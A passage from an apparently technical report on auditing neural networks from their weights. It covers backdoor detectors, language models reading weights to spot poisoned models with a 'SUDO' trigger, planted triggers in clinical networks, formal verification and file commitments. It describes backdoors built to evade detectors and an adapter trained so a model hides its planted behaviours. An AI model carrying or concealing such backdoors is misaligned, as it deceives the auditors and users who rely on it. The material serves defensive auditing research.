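Training the oracle to compute a network's output first did not reliably improve its detection of backdoors either. In an earlier phase, the researchers trained Qwen to do the matrix multiplications in a small transformer, while ordinary code handled the steps in between. Qwen and the code together predicted the outputs of new transformers with 99% accuracy, which amounts to running them. Starting the oracle's training from this version of Qwen raised its AUROC on standard backdoors from 0.89 to 0.97, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.57 on last-position backdoors and from 0.77 to 0.50 on faint ones.

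The biggest limitation is scale. Each target had about 2,000 weights, not counting its embedding table, which the oracle was not given. A language model with 190 million weights, still small by current standards, is about 95,000 times larger. The paper estimates that feeding in whole weight matrices takes too much compute beyond a few million parameters, and it did not test ways of compressing them.

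An attacker could also train a backdoor to evade the oracle. The disguised backdoors were designed to evade the hand-made statistics, so the oracle's score of 0.82 does not show how well it would detect backdoors made by an attacker who had a copy of it. *Weight Oracles* notes that an attacker can use cryptography to build a backdoor that a defender has no efficient way to trigger. It predicts that detecting such backdoors will take an oracle that runs parts of the target network, which would no longer be static inspection.

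### What an alarm is worth

At one threshold, the oracle detected 94% of the standard backdoors and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean networks. If an auditor could achieve the same rates on 1,000 downloaded model files, 10 of which had backdoors, they would expect to flag about 9 of those 10 and about 198 clean files.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | about 9 | about 1 | 10 |
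| Clean | 198 | 792 | 990 |

Of about 207 flagged files, only 9 have backdoors. The chance that a flagged file has one is:

```
P(backdoor | alarm) = (0.94 × 0.01) / (0.94 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) ≈ 0.045
```

An alarm therefore raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 4.5%. This doesn't justify rejecting a supplier's model, but the auditor could use the result to decide which files to examine first. For files that pass, the probability falls from 1% to less than 0.1%, as long as any backdoors are of the kind the detector can catch.

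The same alarm is much more likely to be correct if the auditor already has grounds for suspicion. If a whistleblower's account puts the probability of a backdoor in a particular file at 50%, an alarm raises it to 82%. An auditor screening a large repository with few backdoors mostly needs a detector that raises fewer false alarms. For half the alarms in the example to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about 1% of clean files.

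The 20% is a rough estimate. If it comes from 10 alarms among 50 clean networks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. Clean models in a public repository also vary far more than 50 toy transformers from one laboratory, so a threshold set on the toy models could flag a very different share of the public ones.

### General-purpose models as weight readers

On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT claimed that GPT-6 Astra could read and write weights without the special training the oracle needed. They called this "weight-space programming" and proposed that such models could audit other models for hidden problems without running them, though they did not test this on backdoors. They published complete logs of their experiments, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*.

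Their best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with roughly 800 million weights. Astra changed 131,072 of them, and the model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), a Russian-language report, explains what Astra repaired. Before the edit, 93% of Qwen's answers reached the length limit of 32,768 tokens, often because the model kept repeating parts of its reasoning. Astra traced this to a direction in the weights of two layers, and adjusting it cut the share to 33.1%. The same approach produced no significant improvement in Gemma 3 270M, which rarely got stuck in loops and instead made mistakes in arithmetic and algebra.

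Astra used Python and studied Qwen's answers to practice problems, so this was not static inspection. The result better supports the claim that an AI agent can diagnose a fault in a model it can run. Goworek and colleagues also cite an analysis by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply under other text-generation settings.

The critics mostly accepted that Astra had done something useful but disputed how unusual it was. Goedecke argued that language models are not superhuman at this work, since a few lines of code reveal the same game layouts. Neel Nanda, who researches how language models work internally, called Astra "surprisingly capable of doing old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". Honnibal's objection about the mix of set-ups matters most to an auditor who cannot run the model, because few of the experiments used raw weights alone.

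Those few involved small networks, such as ones that play video games. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, repeated them. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts when given the weights of networks for Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway. Both models did no better than guessing when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, so their answers depended on the weights.

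Smaller models were less reliable. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) reported success with a model that runs on a personal computer. When Goworek and colleagues tested this model 132 times, it named the right game 50 times (38%), compared with 15% for shuffled weights. The model got some information from the weights, but an auditor should not rely on a single correct answer from it.

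Naming a familiar game is much easier than explaining a network, so Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs. Given an earlier network that had learned to use only six holes, it found exactly those six. But it incorrectly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it and avoiding the "do nothing" action.

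In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that fires at it. Astra correctly described an object that moves down past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row. It never identified the hazards as shots from the ship, and it named the game Frogger every time. It read the positions from the first layer, where they are visible, and filled in the rules from familiar games. An equivalent result for the company's ranking model would identify which parts of a CV the model uses but not how it uses them.

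Static reading worked far better on networks that a language model had written. Astra wrote a network to play Breakout with 20,486 weights, only 815 of which were nonzero. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated this network back into an ordinary program without being allowed to run it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Astra had written the network as a set of explicit rules, so there were rules to recover. A network of the same design trained in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, and most networks that an auditor receives will have been trained that way.

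### When the reader supplies the meaning

In the games experiments, the reader was told what each part of the input represented. Ahmed (2026) removed most of this help in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five image datasets and gave every weight to Claude Opus 5.5 as text. Claude had no tools and was not given the class names.

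Opus 5.5 was good at local arithmetic. It correctly calculated from one network's stored statistics that training had stopped after about three steps. It also identified CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, and found that the output weights fell into two groups matching those two categories.

Ahmed then changed the order of the ten outputs without changing what the network could recognise. Opus 5.5 used the weights to find the vehicle group in its new position, at outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. However, it assumed that the classes were in the order it remembered from a well-known dataset, so it took the automobile and truck outputs for deer and horse. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

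A less famous dataset led to a similar error. One network classified satellite images of land with 99.57% accuracy, but Opus 5.5 concluded with 70% confidence that the network had been trained on photographs of animals. Opus correctly linked a feature for the colour green to one output, but identified that output as "frog" when it was trees.

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and on one language model. It may also be impossible for any reader to follow 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply, so the same model might do better with a calculator. But the reordering test is a useful check on any AI-written audit report, because reordering the outputs should not mislead a reader that relies on what the weights do.

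### Finding a poisoned model without finding the backdoor

Goworek and colleagues also tested the auditing proposal. They trained pairs of language models with 190 million weights, one clean and one poisoned to write gibberish whenever the keyword "SUDO" appeared in angle brackets. Astra received both sets of weights as text and could read and write files but not run code. The researchers told it that one model in each pair was poisoned and asked which, so guessing would be right half the time. They also tested it on pairs of adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B.

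| What the reader had to identify | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 |
| Model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 30 of 64 | No better than chance |

The figures for Qwen3.8-27B exclude runs that reached the turn limit, which were 4 of 32 for the model poisoned throughout training and 11 of 32 for the one poisoned after training.

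Guessing would produce 10 correct answers out of 10 about once in a thousand tries, but it would produce 7 or more about 17% of the time, so the score of 7 is weak evidence of any ability. Guessing would produce 23 or more correct answers out of 32 only about 1% of the time, but all 32 cases used the same four adapters, two harmless and two malicious. The 10 out of 10 came from repeated readings of one pair of models, so it shows that Astra was consistent about that pair but is little evidence of how many other poisoned models it would catch.

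The difference between the two poisoned models probably comes from when each was poisoned. The researchers trained the first separately from its clean partner, so their weights differed throughout. They made the second by training the clean model a little further, which changed all its weights slightly. An attacker who tampers with a published model would usually produce the second kind.

Astra's explanations were wrong even when its choice was right. In every run on the model poisoned throughout training, it cited the embeddings of a few special tokens, which looked trained in one model and untouched in the other. Astra wrongly concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The attack's planted output was gibberish drawn from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens, which is probably how they entered the training data. An attack that planted fluent English would probably not leave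 this trace.

For the model poisoned afterwards, Astra mostly pointed to the output weights for the token that ends a text, and concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early. For the adapters, it focused on which layers had changed most. Astra did not find the trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of its runs, including all 64 attempts on backdoored adapters, where the planted behaviour was to insert malicious links or refuse to help.

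The model really was poisoned, but an auditor who copied Astra's explanation into a report would make a false statement about it. The company could test the special tokens, show that they trigger nothing, and appear to refute the finding. The auditor could more safely report only that certain tokens have unexpectedly trained embeddings, and ask the company for the training data that contained them.

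The test was easier than a real audit because Astra knew that exactly one file in each pair was bad and could compare the two, while an auditor usually has one file and doesn't know whether it is bad. It was also harder, because Astra could not run code, even though static inspection allows it. An auditor could calculate a singular value or subtract one model from another with a short script. Goworek and colleagues mention recent reports by Fatih Bulut of AI agents succeeding at comparable audits, though on much smaller networks or with the help of Python. Their own study took three days, and language models from the families they were testing wrote most of the code, which nobody has independently reviewed.

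One of the original MIT experiments suggests that running a model might reveal behaviour that its weights alone do not. Ahmed reports that Astra could not identify from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered its users. Astra could identify it after gaining access to the models' attention patterns, which exist only while a model is processing text.

### Models that describe their own changes

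Some methods find hidden behaviour by having an altered copy of the model describe what changed in its weights. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter to do this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They started with 4,760 sets of weight changes, each of which gave a language model a hidden tendency to bring up one topic. For example, one version brought up the NBA, the American basketball league, only when the user's message began with a certain code. They then trained the adapter on 4,660 of these versions so that each would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?"

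On the other 100 versions, a language model gave the answers an average score of 4.76 on a five-point scale. Answers to the same question without the adapter scored 1.21, and guesses at the topic based on replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger it had not been trained on, scoring 4.66 and 4.58 depending on where the character appeared.

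These descriptions are much more informative than anything Astra produced from raw weights, and the auditor does not need to know the trigger. But generating them takes forward passes of the audited model with the adapter attached, so an auditor who has only files cannot use the method. The method also requires a known base model and thousands of examples of planted behaviour, and all the examples in this test were of the same type. An adapter that has learned to name favourite topics may not produce a useful description of a model that gives top scores to CVs with a "Norling certificate".

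The scanner Microsoft describes also runs the suspect model. It prompts the model with special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, which can lead a backdoored model to repeat fragments of the examples used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger. Microsoft also found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work. An auditor who can run the company's model might therefore set off its backdoor with "Norling certified" without finding the exact phrase.

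## Auditing small decision networks: reading, testing and proof

Some small decision networks come with a complete description of correct behaviour, which an auditor searching a language model for a backdoor does not have. If a hospital uses a network to apply four written rules, the auditor can say what the network should answer for every possible input, and the network's file may hold only a few hundred numbers. Static inspection is most likely to work under these conditions, and two studies from November 2026 tried it on clinical networks of this kind. Formal verification, which proves mathematically how a network behaves, also works best on small networks.

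### Radiotherapy networks with planted flaws

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans. Each request consists of eight numbers, mostly dose limits and volumes. The network either passes the request to automated planning or escalates it to a physicist. It must escalate if at least one of four rules applies, and only then:

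- **Rule A:** the dose that the target must receive is higher than the maximum allowed anywhere in it.
- **Rule B:** so much of the jawbone lies inside the target that the plan cannot respect the jawbone's own limit.
- **Rule C:** the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy permits.
- **Rule D:** the request names a structure that is missing from the patient's data.

The researchers planted flaws through the training data. For some networks, the training requests broke one rule only when they also broke another. If every request that broke the jawbone rule also broke rule A, the network could learn to ignore the jawbone. It would pass any test drawn from the same data, but approve a request that broke only the jawbone rule. Other networks learned an outdated radiation dose threshold for the spinal cord, shifted by 3 gray (Gy). A third group learned a hidden trigger that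 made them approve requests with a missing structure if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the network's weights as text, with no data, tools or code. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol and, if not, where the network deviated. The researchers then checked Opus's claims on about 420,000 synthetic requests. The main networks had 433 parameters each (weights and added constants), and the table compares Opus with three other methods on the 18 that were flawed.

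| Planted flaw | Opus, weights only | Simple weight statistic | Opus, up to 150 test requests, no weights | Running the network against the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule ignored | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Cord threshold shifted | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Hidden trigger | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Opus named the broken rule in 16 of 18 networks. With so few networks, the true rate could be anywhere from 67% to 97%. The protocol alone would not have led Opus to these answers. When asked for a best guess without the weights, it picked rule B all three times and expected the network to escalate too many requests, but the planted flaw made the network escalate too few.

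The shifted threshold shows how a reader can get from weights to a diagnosis. Some units in the first layer compare the lowest achievable cord dose, called the floor, with the requested limit:

```
unit = ReLU( w · (floor − limit)/10 + b )

The unit switches on when  floor − limit = −10·b/w
```

With w = 1 and b = −0.26, for example, the unit stays at zero until the limit is 2.6 Gy below the floor. The earliest such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 Gy in the three flawed networks, and at 0.03 Gy or less in every other network that had one. Opus did this calculation, but a short script can also do it. For the ignored rules, a script only had to find the inputs with the smallest first-layer weights. Nusrat and Nusrat chose both statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, whereas Opus had to work out what to look for.

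Running the networks was faster than either. The protocol can be written as a program, so the researchers compared its answers with those of all 21 networks in the main experiment, three of which were healthy. This took 0.4 seconds. On roughly 400,000 requests, the networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold each made at least 10,523 errors, and the healthy ones each made at most three. The requests excluded the trigger's range of volumes, but the trigger networks each made 354 to 473 errors, probably because they had not learned the range precisely. An attacker who planted a more precise trigger might leave no errors outside its range.

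### Why clearing a network is harder

An auditor can show that a network breaks the protocol by finding one request that it gets wrong, but to show that it follows the protocol, the auditor has to rule out such a request anywhere in the permitted range of eight inputs.

Opus read five healthy networks and cleared two without being forced to answer, one of them only after 38 minutes. It called a third healthy when the researchers demanded a verdict, but described this as "a tentative reading of the weights, not a checked result". On the fourth it raised a false alarm, and its proposed repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, so Opus might do better without interruptions. But it also declared one of the trigger networks healthy, and a hospital that relied on this verdict would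 have put a flawed network into use.

The ignored rules and shifted thresholds that Opus found were all visible in single units, such as one that switched on too late. Correct behaviour depends on how all the units combine, so an auditor cannot confirm it from any single unit. Nusrat and Nusrat think that hidden triggers, too, most likely cannot be found one unit at a time. An auditor who finds one flaw also learns little about others. Four networks from a pilot ignored the jawbone rule, as the researchers had planned, but they also had an unintended flaw and approved 24% to 28% of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Opus reported the planted flaw in all four and the unintended one in none.

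Testing cannot prove that a network is free of errors either. If a network makes no errors on 416,809 random requests, its error rate on requests drawn in the same way is probably below 7 in a million, but rarer errors can remain. When Opus repaired the four pilot networks, a test of 190,778 requests found no correct decisions that its edits had made wrong, but a search of 24.7 million more found between 1 and 16 per network.

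Four of the five "healthy" networks made between one and seven errors on the test requests. Opus had to say whether each network followed the protocol for *every* request, so the strictly correct answer for those four was no. An auditor certifying a network has to decide whether a handful of errors in hundreds of thousands of requests matters.

### Reading weights and computing with them

Liu and Yang tested how much a reader without tools can work out about a network as networks grow. They simulated groups of 20,000 patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained networks to predict who would die within a month. The larger networks had 20 inputs, ten of which were made-up laboratory values, so that medical knowledge could not help the reader. In some networks, risk rose once one of these values passed a threshold, and in others only when two values were both high. GPT-6 Astra had to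 write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. The researchers counted the planted relationship as recovered if the formula contained it in the right direction and at at least half its strength.

| Weights in the network | Weights in the prompt, no tools | Calculator with weights and predictions | Calculator with predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 353 | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
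| 1,217 | 5 of 6 | not tested | not tested |
| 3,457 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 11,009 | not tested | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| 38,401 | not tested | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Without tools, Astra's results on networks with 3,457 weights varied widely between attempts on the same network. In the failed attempts, Astra wrote that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. It instead derived a linear formula from the network's behavior near one typical patient and applied it to everyone else. The calculation for that patient was correct, but the formula missed the planted relationship.

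With a calculator, Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, including six, not shown in the table, on a network with an extra layer. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did as well with a calculator that gave only predictions as with one that also held the weights. But both calculators could run the network. Liu and Yang did not test one that held the weights but could not produce predictions, so their results do not show how much an auditor could gain from code alone when running the network is forbidden.

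A second experiment was closer to a bias audit. The researchers altered the training records so that many deaths among women farmers over 65 went unrecorded, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network trained on these records underestimated the group's risk by 1.6 on the log-odds scale, so it would predict a 17% risk for a patient whose true risk was 50%. Astra found the group in all six runs with a calculator. Without one, it found the group in two of three runs when clearly instructed to choose its own assumptions. A simple script that searched combinations of patient characteristics found the group in under a second, though it placed the age boundary at 70. The researchers had designed the script knowing what kind of group to look for.

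Accurate reading can still mislead an auditor. In the networks with nothing planted, Astra listed three to eight "unexpected" relationships per run when it had a calculator. It measured these features of the networks correctly, but they were small accidents of training. Repeating the training does not always expose such accidents. Three networks trained on different samples of the same patients agreed on relationships that did not exist in the simulated population.

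### What carries over to larger models

Auditors can reasonably use queries instead of weights for networks like Liu and Yang's, where 20 inputs affect the output smoothly and a few thousand well-chosen queries reveal most of the pattern. But queries can miss a narrow trigger, even in a small network. The radiotherapy networks have just eight inputs, yet Opus found only one of three triggers with its 150 test requests. Queries cannot cover a language model's inputs in the same way, because a message of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible forms.

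The studies give equally little support for reading the weights of large models. The largest network that Astra analysed with a calculator had 38,401 weights, about a five-thousandth of the 190 million in the small language models that the Alan Turing Institute poisoned. Nusrat and Nusrat tried networks of up to 4,801 parameters, and Opus repaired these as quickly as the smallest ones. But these networks had only the jawbone flaw, which the simple weight statistic also found at every size. Printing a network's weights takes about ten characters per parameter, so the method could not handle the networks that outline organs in medical scans, which have millions of parameters.

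### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can guarantee that a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given range, which reading and testing cannot. The auditor specifies the range and the condition, and a program called a verifier tries either to prove that the condition always holds or to find an input that violates it.

The simplest technique carries intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Take the small network that computes the distance between its inputs, and let both inputs lie anywhere from 0 to 1:

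```
x1 − x2  is in [−1, 1],   so  h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)  is in [0, 1]
x2 − x1  is in [−1, 1],   so  h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)  is in [0, 1]

y = h1 + h2  is in [0, 2]
```

This proves that the output never exceeds 2. The true maximum is 1, because two numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart. The bound is too high because the intervals allow h1 and h2 to both be 1 at once, when one of them is always zero. If the auditor had to show that y stays below 1.5, this calculation would not prove it, even though it is true.

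Splitting the problem into two cases solves this:

```
Case 1, x1 ≥ x2:   h1 is in [0, 1],   h2 = 0,             y is in [0, 1]
Case 2, x1 < x2:   h1 = 0,            h2 is in [0, 1],    y is in [0, 1]
```

Every input belongs to one of the cases, so y never exceeds 1. The proof covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

Larger networks may need many more splits. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input on, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds or rules out violations in every network.

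In practice, a verifier can often avoid most of the splits. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that splits on a unit only when it has to. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the resulting bounds often settled the rest. They tested it on 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, built for a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out faults between the tested cases.

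Reluplex proved for 42 of the networks that they never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It took about 110 hours to prove another property, about distant and slower aircraft, for 41 networks, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's output contradicted the lookup table the network was meant to replace, which confirmed a problem already seen in simulations.

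Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between 13 programs, tested on networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a violation. The test problems included the aircraft networks, with a limit of about two minutes per property.

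A network's size does not reliably indicate what a verifier can prove about it. The contest's 18 problems for the network with 138 million parameters, which classifies photographs, concern small changes to particular photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. A proof would show that one photograph keeps its label under such changes, but not that the network labels photographs correctly in general. The contest's image transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the problems for them allow each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range, roughly one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

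Some verification problems still require a lot of computation at this scale. The contest organisers describe 60,000 checks on six image classifiers that developers had trained to be easier to verify. Even with 1,000 seconds per check, α,β-CROWN left about 5% of the checks unresolved.

An auditor also has to trust the verifier, which is itself software. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. One early prototype did so 955 times and α,β-CROWN once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Some of Opus's repairs to Nusrat and Nusrat's networks used weights of 100,000 or more. These repairs worked in ordinary arithmetic, but in the 16-bit format that many companies use to run networks faster, most of them caused the score to overflow, and the networks sent every request to automated planning. A proof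 about the stored weights would have to cover the number format in which the hospital runs them.

### Proofs and estimates from a network's mechanism

A verifier does not use an explanation of why a network works. Some researchers hope that explaining the mechanism can shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

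One way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million inputs, and each extra number multiplies this by 64. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if attention always favours larger numbers, a proof can treat large groups of inputs together. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. A poor explanation lowers the guaranteed accuracy or lengthens the proof, but the guarantee from a valid proof still holds. An auditor could therefore use a developer's explanation without having to trust it.

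Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation did not cover. Suppose 100 leftover terms can each shift the output by up to 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would shift the output by 10. If their directions were random, the total shift would usually be about 1. In deeper networks these allowances build up across layers, and the guarantee may become too weak to use. The researchers did not test networks with more than one layer, and they suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case.

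The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, works on such estimates. In 2025 it made "outperforming random sampling" its central goal, according to Eric (2025), in *ARC progress update*. The idea is to calculate a network's average output from its weights more accurately than one could by running it on random inputs for the same computing cost. The small distance network shows how. Suppose its two inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1:

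```
x1 − x2 also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 2

mean of h1 = √2 / √(2π) ≈ 0.564        mean of h2 is the same

mean of y  ≈ 0.564 + 0.564 ≈ 1.13
```

The calculation is exact and doesn't require running any inputs through the network. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.09. In a deeper network, the values after the first layer no longer follow a bell curve, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates these values by their means, their correlations and further statistics that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the paper's best methods were more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more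 than 100. The advantage was larger for outputs that random inputs seldom produce.

That would be valuable for finding behaviour that tests almost never trigger, but so far the method works on untrained networks with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents this as an early step towards trained networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes a much more ambitious conjecture that a calculation based on a network's structure can match random sampling for any quantity that sampling can estimate. Even if this is true, an auditor might receive a number without an explanation they can understand. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains that the account of a network's structure could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because it is meant for an algorithm. The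 number would also be only an estimate, so it could not certify that a violation never happens.

### Every method needs a specification

All these methods compare a network with a written statement of what it should do. For the radiotherapy networks, this statement is short. Let "forced" be the volume of jawbone inside the target minus 5% of the target's volume:

```
required target dose > maximum dose                        →  score > 0
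forced > 0.1  and  required target dose > jawbone limit    →  score > 0
cord limit < cord floor                                    →  score > 0
a structure is missing                                     →  score > 0
none of the above                                          →  score ≤ 0
```

Apart from a small tolerance around each threshold, these five lines are the whole protocol. Nusrat and Nusrat did not run a formal verifier, but they expect one would do better than Opus on networks of this size. They also point out that a few lines of code could apply the protocol exactly. A hospital has little need for a neural network if someone can specify every correct answer. Companies mostly use networks for tasks where nobody can do this, such as judging a CV.

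A partial specification can still be useful, as it was for the aircraft networks, but it can also be wrong. One of Katz and colleagues' properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slower. Reluplex correctly found violations of this property in 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

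Fairness can be written down in several ways that disagree. Two possible requirements for a network that scores job applicants are:

```
Same treatment:   changing only the applicant's sex changes the score by at most ε
Similar rates:    share of women accepted ≥ k × share of men accepted
```

A verifier could check from the weights alone whether changing only an applicant's gender can change the score by more than ε. Consider two small hiring networks with identical activations. Network A gives 2e points to anyone with e years of experience, so it passes even with ε = 0. Network B gives every woman one point less than a man with the same experience, so it fails for any ε below 1. The check is hard for larger networks because the verifier has to reason about two linked copies of the network. Katz and colleagues tried a similar check with two copies and succeeded only on small networks.

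The network that rejects people with long career breaks passes the first requirement because sex is not one of its inputs. It accepts 40% of women and 90% of men, so it fails the second for any k above 0.44. But those percentages depend on who applies, which cannot be read from the weights. A duty to avoid discrimination does not by itself specify which formula the auditor should use, or the value of ε or k.

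Liu and Yang ran into the same difficulty. They asked Astra to find patients whose predicted risk was lower or higher than their other characteristics implied, or to repair such a distortion. Astra declined in 17 of 21 runs under the default instruction. One reason it gave was that nobody had defined what the other characteristics implied. Liu and Yang accept that its arguments were mathematically correct. When they told Astra to choose a sensible reference itself, it answered every time.

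Supplying a reference did not prevent false alarms. In one version of the prompt, Liu and Yang defined the expected risk as a sum of separate effects, one for each characteristic. Every run that answered this version raised a false alarm on the unbiased network, about patients with a very low laboratory value. The network does depart from a simple sum for those patients, so Astra had applied the definition correctly, but the definition did not capture the bias the researchers had in mind.

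Language is even harder to specify. One set of problems in the 2026 verification contest is based on a duty in EU law for chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It uses an existing dataset of ways users ask "Are you a robot?" and adds generated variations with the same meaning. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers. Each group of variations defines a box, the smallest that contains all its vectors, and the verifier must prove that a small classifier recognises every point in the box as such a question.

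This is a precise, checkable claim about stored vectors, and the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters. A user could still phrase the question so that the encoder places it outside every box. Even if the classifier recognises the question, the proof does not show whether the chatbot then tells the user that it is a machine.

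## From the inspected file to the system in use

A proof about a network's weights covers only the file the auditor opened. It applies to users only if the company runs that file and the software around it does not change the result. Even if an auditor has read the applicant-ranking company's checkpoint correctly and found no fault in it, the regulator wants to know whether the product treats applicants lawfully, which also depends on facts outside the checkpoint.

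### Tying a file to a commitment

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

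A company can commit to a model without revealing it by sending the regulator a hash of the checkpoint on the day of certification and keeping the checkpoint itself. An auditor who later receives a checkpoint can compute its hash without running the model. If the two hashes match, the file is identical to the one the company committed to.

A plain hash does not hide content that is easy to guess. If a record contains only "accept" or "reject", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number r, which it keeps secret until the audit:

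```
commitment = SHA-256(r, record)
```

A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. Reordering the hidden units of the small distance network changes its file and therefore its hash, but not its outputs. Companies also store weights with fewer bits to save memory, which changes the hash and may change the outputs slightly. In a common 16-bit format, the closest number to 0.1 is about 0.09998. In the version of the distance network with incoming weights of 10 and −10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, the output for (7, 4) becomes 2.9993 instead of 3. If the company's software rejected everyone with an output of 3 or more, this rounding would change the decision. The auditor can ask for the program that did the rounding, apply it to the certified file and check whether the result has the same hash as the company's rounded file.

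A matching hash does not show which file serves users, because the company could certify one checkpoint and run another. It also does not cover an adapter loaded separately. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted hidden behaviours in the language model Llama 3.3 70B with one adapter and used a second to train the model not to admit them. If a company ran such adapters with the public Llama checkpoint, the checkpoint's hash would still match. The commitment should cover every file the server loads, and the auditor needs evidence from the server itself that it loads nothing else.

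### Testing whether one model descends from another

When two hashes differ, the auditor can still compare matching weight matrices to test whether the models are related. Two unrelated matrices with a million random entries each typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.001 of zero. If further training changes a matrix by a tenth of its norm, in a direction unrelated to the original weights, its cosine similarity with the original is still about 0.995. High similarity across many large matrices is therefore strong evidence of a common ancestor. Some small sets of weights are useless for this test because they start at 1 in most models and stay close to it.

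A company could try to hide a model's origin by reordering the model's hidden units. This can bring the cosine between its vectors and those of the original model close to zero, unless the auditor first matches the two models' units.

Even a very high similarity does not show that two models behave alike. All 56 of Sheshadri and colleagues' main test models come from the same Llama model, yet they have 14 different hidden behaviours between them. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) relies on the fact that models fine-tuned from the same base can often be averaged, weight by weight, into a model that shows some of each one's behaviour. An auditor can use a lineage test to choose the right base model for a comparison, but not to apply a safety finding about one descendant to another.

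### Where a saved activation came from

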